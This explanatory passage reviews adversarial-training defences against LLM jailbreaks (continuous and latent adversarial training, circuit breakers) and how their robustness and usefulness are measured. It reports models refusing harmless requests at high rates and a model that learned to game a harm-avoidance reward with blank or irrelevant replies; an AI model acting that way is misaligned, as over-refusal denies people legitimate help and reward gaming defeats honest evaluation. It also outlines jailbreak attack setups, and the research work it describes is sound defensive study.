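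In language models, clean error has two separate counterparts. The model may lose ability, giving fewer correct answers on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding, or it may refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, like the constant classifier.

A model could refuse nearly everything in conversation and still keep its scores on ability tests, because many multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. These tests also leave out the chat format, the markers that surrounded users' messages when the model learned to refuse.

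In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave 40 harmless requests to R2D2, an early adversarially trained language model, and it answered only 42.5% of them. Yet it scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.3% for a related model without the defence. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so its refusals depended partly on grammar.

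### Adversarial training inside the model

R2D2's training used attacks written in real text. These take a lot of computation because the attacker has to search through combinations of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), a method from Xhonneux and colleagues, instead perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

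1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ.
2. Add a small change δ to the embeddings and adjust it over ten gradient steps to make ŷ more likely, keeping the change to each token within a budget ε.
3. Update the weights to make y more likely and ŷ less likely under this perturbation.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

The loss has one term for each of these aims:

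−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | ordinary request)

The last term serves the same purpose as the clean loss in image training. R2D2's developers had found they needed such a term to stop the model from refusing everything. CAT took about 234,000 passes through the model, compared with 166 million for R2D2.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations in a model's later layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to find these perturbations at several layers at once. They expected this to protect against more kinds of attack, because later layers represent more abstract features. Their main jailbreak defence combined LAT with perturbed embeddings.

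Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so continuous adversarial training (CAT) helps only if the resistance carries over to attacks that people can type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this question in a simplified linear transformer. In practice, the resistance carries over unevenly. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut one attack's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but another's only from 90% to 77.5%.

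### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers change how a model represents harmful content, and training them requires no attacks. The training data consist of harmful answers and harmless conversations. For each text, the method compares the activations h of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original:

harmful text: max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

harmless text: ‖h_new − h_old‖

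The first loss pushes the activations for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one. If the original activations are (3, 4), new activations of (6, 8) point the same way and get the full penalty of 1, while activations of (4, −3) are at right angles to the original and get no penalty. The second loss keeps activations for harmless text where they were. When the model starts a harmful answer, its altered activations should lead to a refusal or incoherent text, either of which Zou and colleagues accept.

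Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on a model that reads images, attacking it with 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 32/255. Circuit breakers cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 91.0% to 14.3%, and lowered its score on a test of image understanding only from 34.7 to 34.2. They point out that the method would not help an image classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

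### Original results and later evaluations

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) retested CAT and LAT. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained circuit breakers to resist attacks spread over several messages. Both papers propose rival methods. The table compares their results with the original ones, in percent before and after the defence. Attack success is averaged over each paper's attacks. The CAT row from Xhonneux and colleagues is for Mistral-7B, and all other rows are for Llama-3-8B.

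| Defence | Tested by | Attack success | Ability | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Xhonneux and colleagues | 80.8 → 31.7 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 0 → 0 |
| CAT | Coalson and Hong | 10.9 → 3.0 | 61.2 → 62.1 | 2 → 82 |
| LAT | Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.6 → 1.8 | 63.8 → 61.3 | 0 → 0.2 |
| LAT | Coalson and Hong | 10.9 → 2.0 | 61.2 → 59.1 | 2 → 40 |
| Circuit breakers | Zou and colleagues | 38.1 → 3.8 | 68.8 → 68.3 | 2.2 → 6.2 |
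| Circuit breakers | Lu and colleagues | 39.2 → 9.0 | 68.3 → 67.7 | 8 → 36 |

The defences lowered attack success in every test and reduced ability only slightly, but the later evaluations found far more refusals of harmless requests, probably mainly because they chose different requests. Xhonneux and colleagues used simple ones such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", and Zou and colleagues used ordinary user requests. Coalson and Hong used XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. On ordinary instructions, their CAT model refused 15% and their LAT model about 2%.

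Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their training data, so XSTest isn't a fair test of their original models. The last row uses another set of borderline requests, OR-Bench. On a third set, PHTest, refusals rose from 13.7% to 52.0%.

Coalson and Hong's XSTest sample had only 50 prompts, but a rise in refusals from 2% to 82% is much too large to be chance. The loss of usefulness varies between models. With CAT, Gemma-2-9B refused 28% of the same prompts and Qwen2.5-14B refused 42%. These are all small open-weight models, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems of 2026.

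Average attack success can also understate a model's vulnerability. *MixAT* (2025) counts a harmful request as a failure if any of several attacks gets the model to answer it, much as AutoAttack combines its results image by image. For CAT on Llama-3-8B, each attack succeeded on an average of 23% of requests, but at least one worked on 82.5%, compared with 90% for the undefended model. The CAT model also refused 52% of XSTest's harmless requests. LAT did better, with at least one attack working on 40% of harmful requests and the model refusing 36% of harmless ones.

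A badly degraded language model can still be easy to attack. One LAT version of Zephyr-7B scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and refused more than half of a set of simple harmless requests. At least one attack still succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests.

Some of the refusals seem avoidable. Lu and colleagues' own method trains the model to separate its activations for harmful text from those for borderline harmless text. The strongest of their three attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against both this method and circuit breakers, but the model trained with their method refused only 8% of OR-Bench, the same as the undefended model. Coalson and Hong varied the weight on harmless requests when they trained Gemma-2-2B with their own method. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from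 0.1% to 1.8%. Their training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably helped.

### Incoherent answers

Circuit breakers can make a model reply to attacks with repeated or meaningless text. This happened so often in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) that the paper leaves out attack success rates for circuit breakers. A grader that checks only for harmful content would count every such reply as a successful defence.

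A meaningless reply to a harmful request is reasonable, since the attacker gets nothing useful. But if the model also gives meaningless replies to harmless requests, a test that looks only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will miss them. Suppose a model gives 80 useful answers, 5 refusals and 15 meaningless replies to 100 harmless requests. The test would report a refusal rate of 5%, although 20% of the requests got no useful answer.

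Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases, as did Coalson and Hong. Zou and colleagues added a check for improbable text when they tested circuit breakers. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used StrongREJECT, an automated grader designed to recognise attacks that only appear to succeed. They retrained circuit breakers without XSTest and found that the Mistral version had a high refusal rate on XSTest because it had learned to output gibberish.

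Checking whether answers to harmful requests are useful lowers the attack success rate, because a model may seem to comply without giving real help. Sheshadri and colleagues used StrongREJECT for their attack tests, but after reading the answers they still estimated that, in some cases, most of the recorded successes were false. Their attack success rates may therefore be too high. A fair evaluation applies the same standard to harmful and harmless requests, counting an answer only if it would help the person who asked.

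The same problem can arise in training. Kim and colleagues first rewarded a model only for avoiding harmful answers. A blank reply would have earned the full reward, and so would an irrelevant one, such as "Cocktails are sweet" in response to a question about petrol bombs. The model's answers became much shorter, and it began to refuse harmless requests. Adding harmless requests to the training, with a separate reward for helpfulness, reduced the problem.

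### The price of each successful defence

Some defences leave the model unchanged and add instructions or filters around it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several of these on models that generate text by diffusion. With two of the defences, the models refused fewer than 1% of questions on standard reasoning, maths and coding tests, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a layered defence lowered attack success on a Qwen model by 29.3 points but raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 9.6% to 19.6%. Attack success fell by 2.9 points for each extra point of refusals, compared with 11.7 points for a simple reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly.

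The reminder has the better ratio, but this doesn't show which defence is better overall, because a weak defence can have an excellent ratio if it barely reduces usefulness. The right choice also depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm a successful attack would do. XSTest results aren't enough to decide, because its prompts are much more likely than ordinary conversation to trigger refusals.

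### Where the comparison with images fails

Tests on CIFAR-10 have an agreed perturbation budget, but jailbreaks have no such limit. An attacker can rewrite a request completely, switch languages or spread it over a long conversation. Without an agreed set of permitted changes, a low attack success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried. CAT has an exact budget, but it applies to embeddings during training and doesn't limit what an attacker can type.

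Small changes in wording can also change the right answer. Replacing "process" with "person" in a question about how to kill a process makes a harmless request harmful, while a completely rewritten request may still mean the same thing. The distance between two texts is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the model should treat them alike.

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can give the same harmful information in countless ways. As *MixAT* notes, making one harmful answer less likely isn't enough. Training also has to make a safe answer more likely, which is one way a model can learn to refuse too much.

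Attack success and clean error are also related differently in chatbots than in image classifiers. An image classifier's clean errors leave the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn. A chatbot's two figures come from separate sets of requests, so refusing harmless requests doesn't reduce the number of harmful ones available to attack. Both figures depend on how readily the model refuses requests in general. People may also disagree about whether refusing a borderline request is an error.
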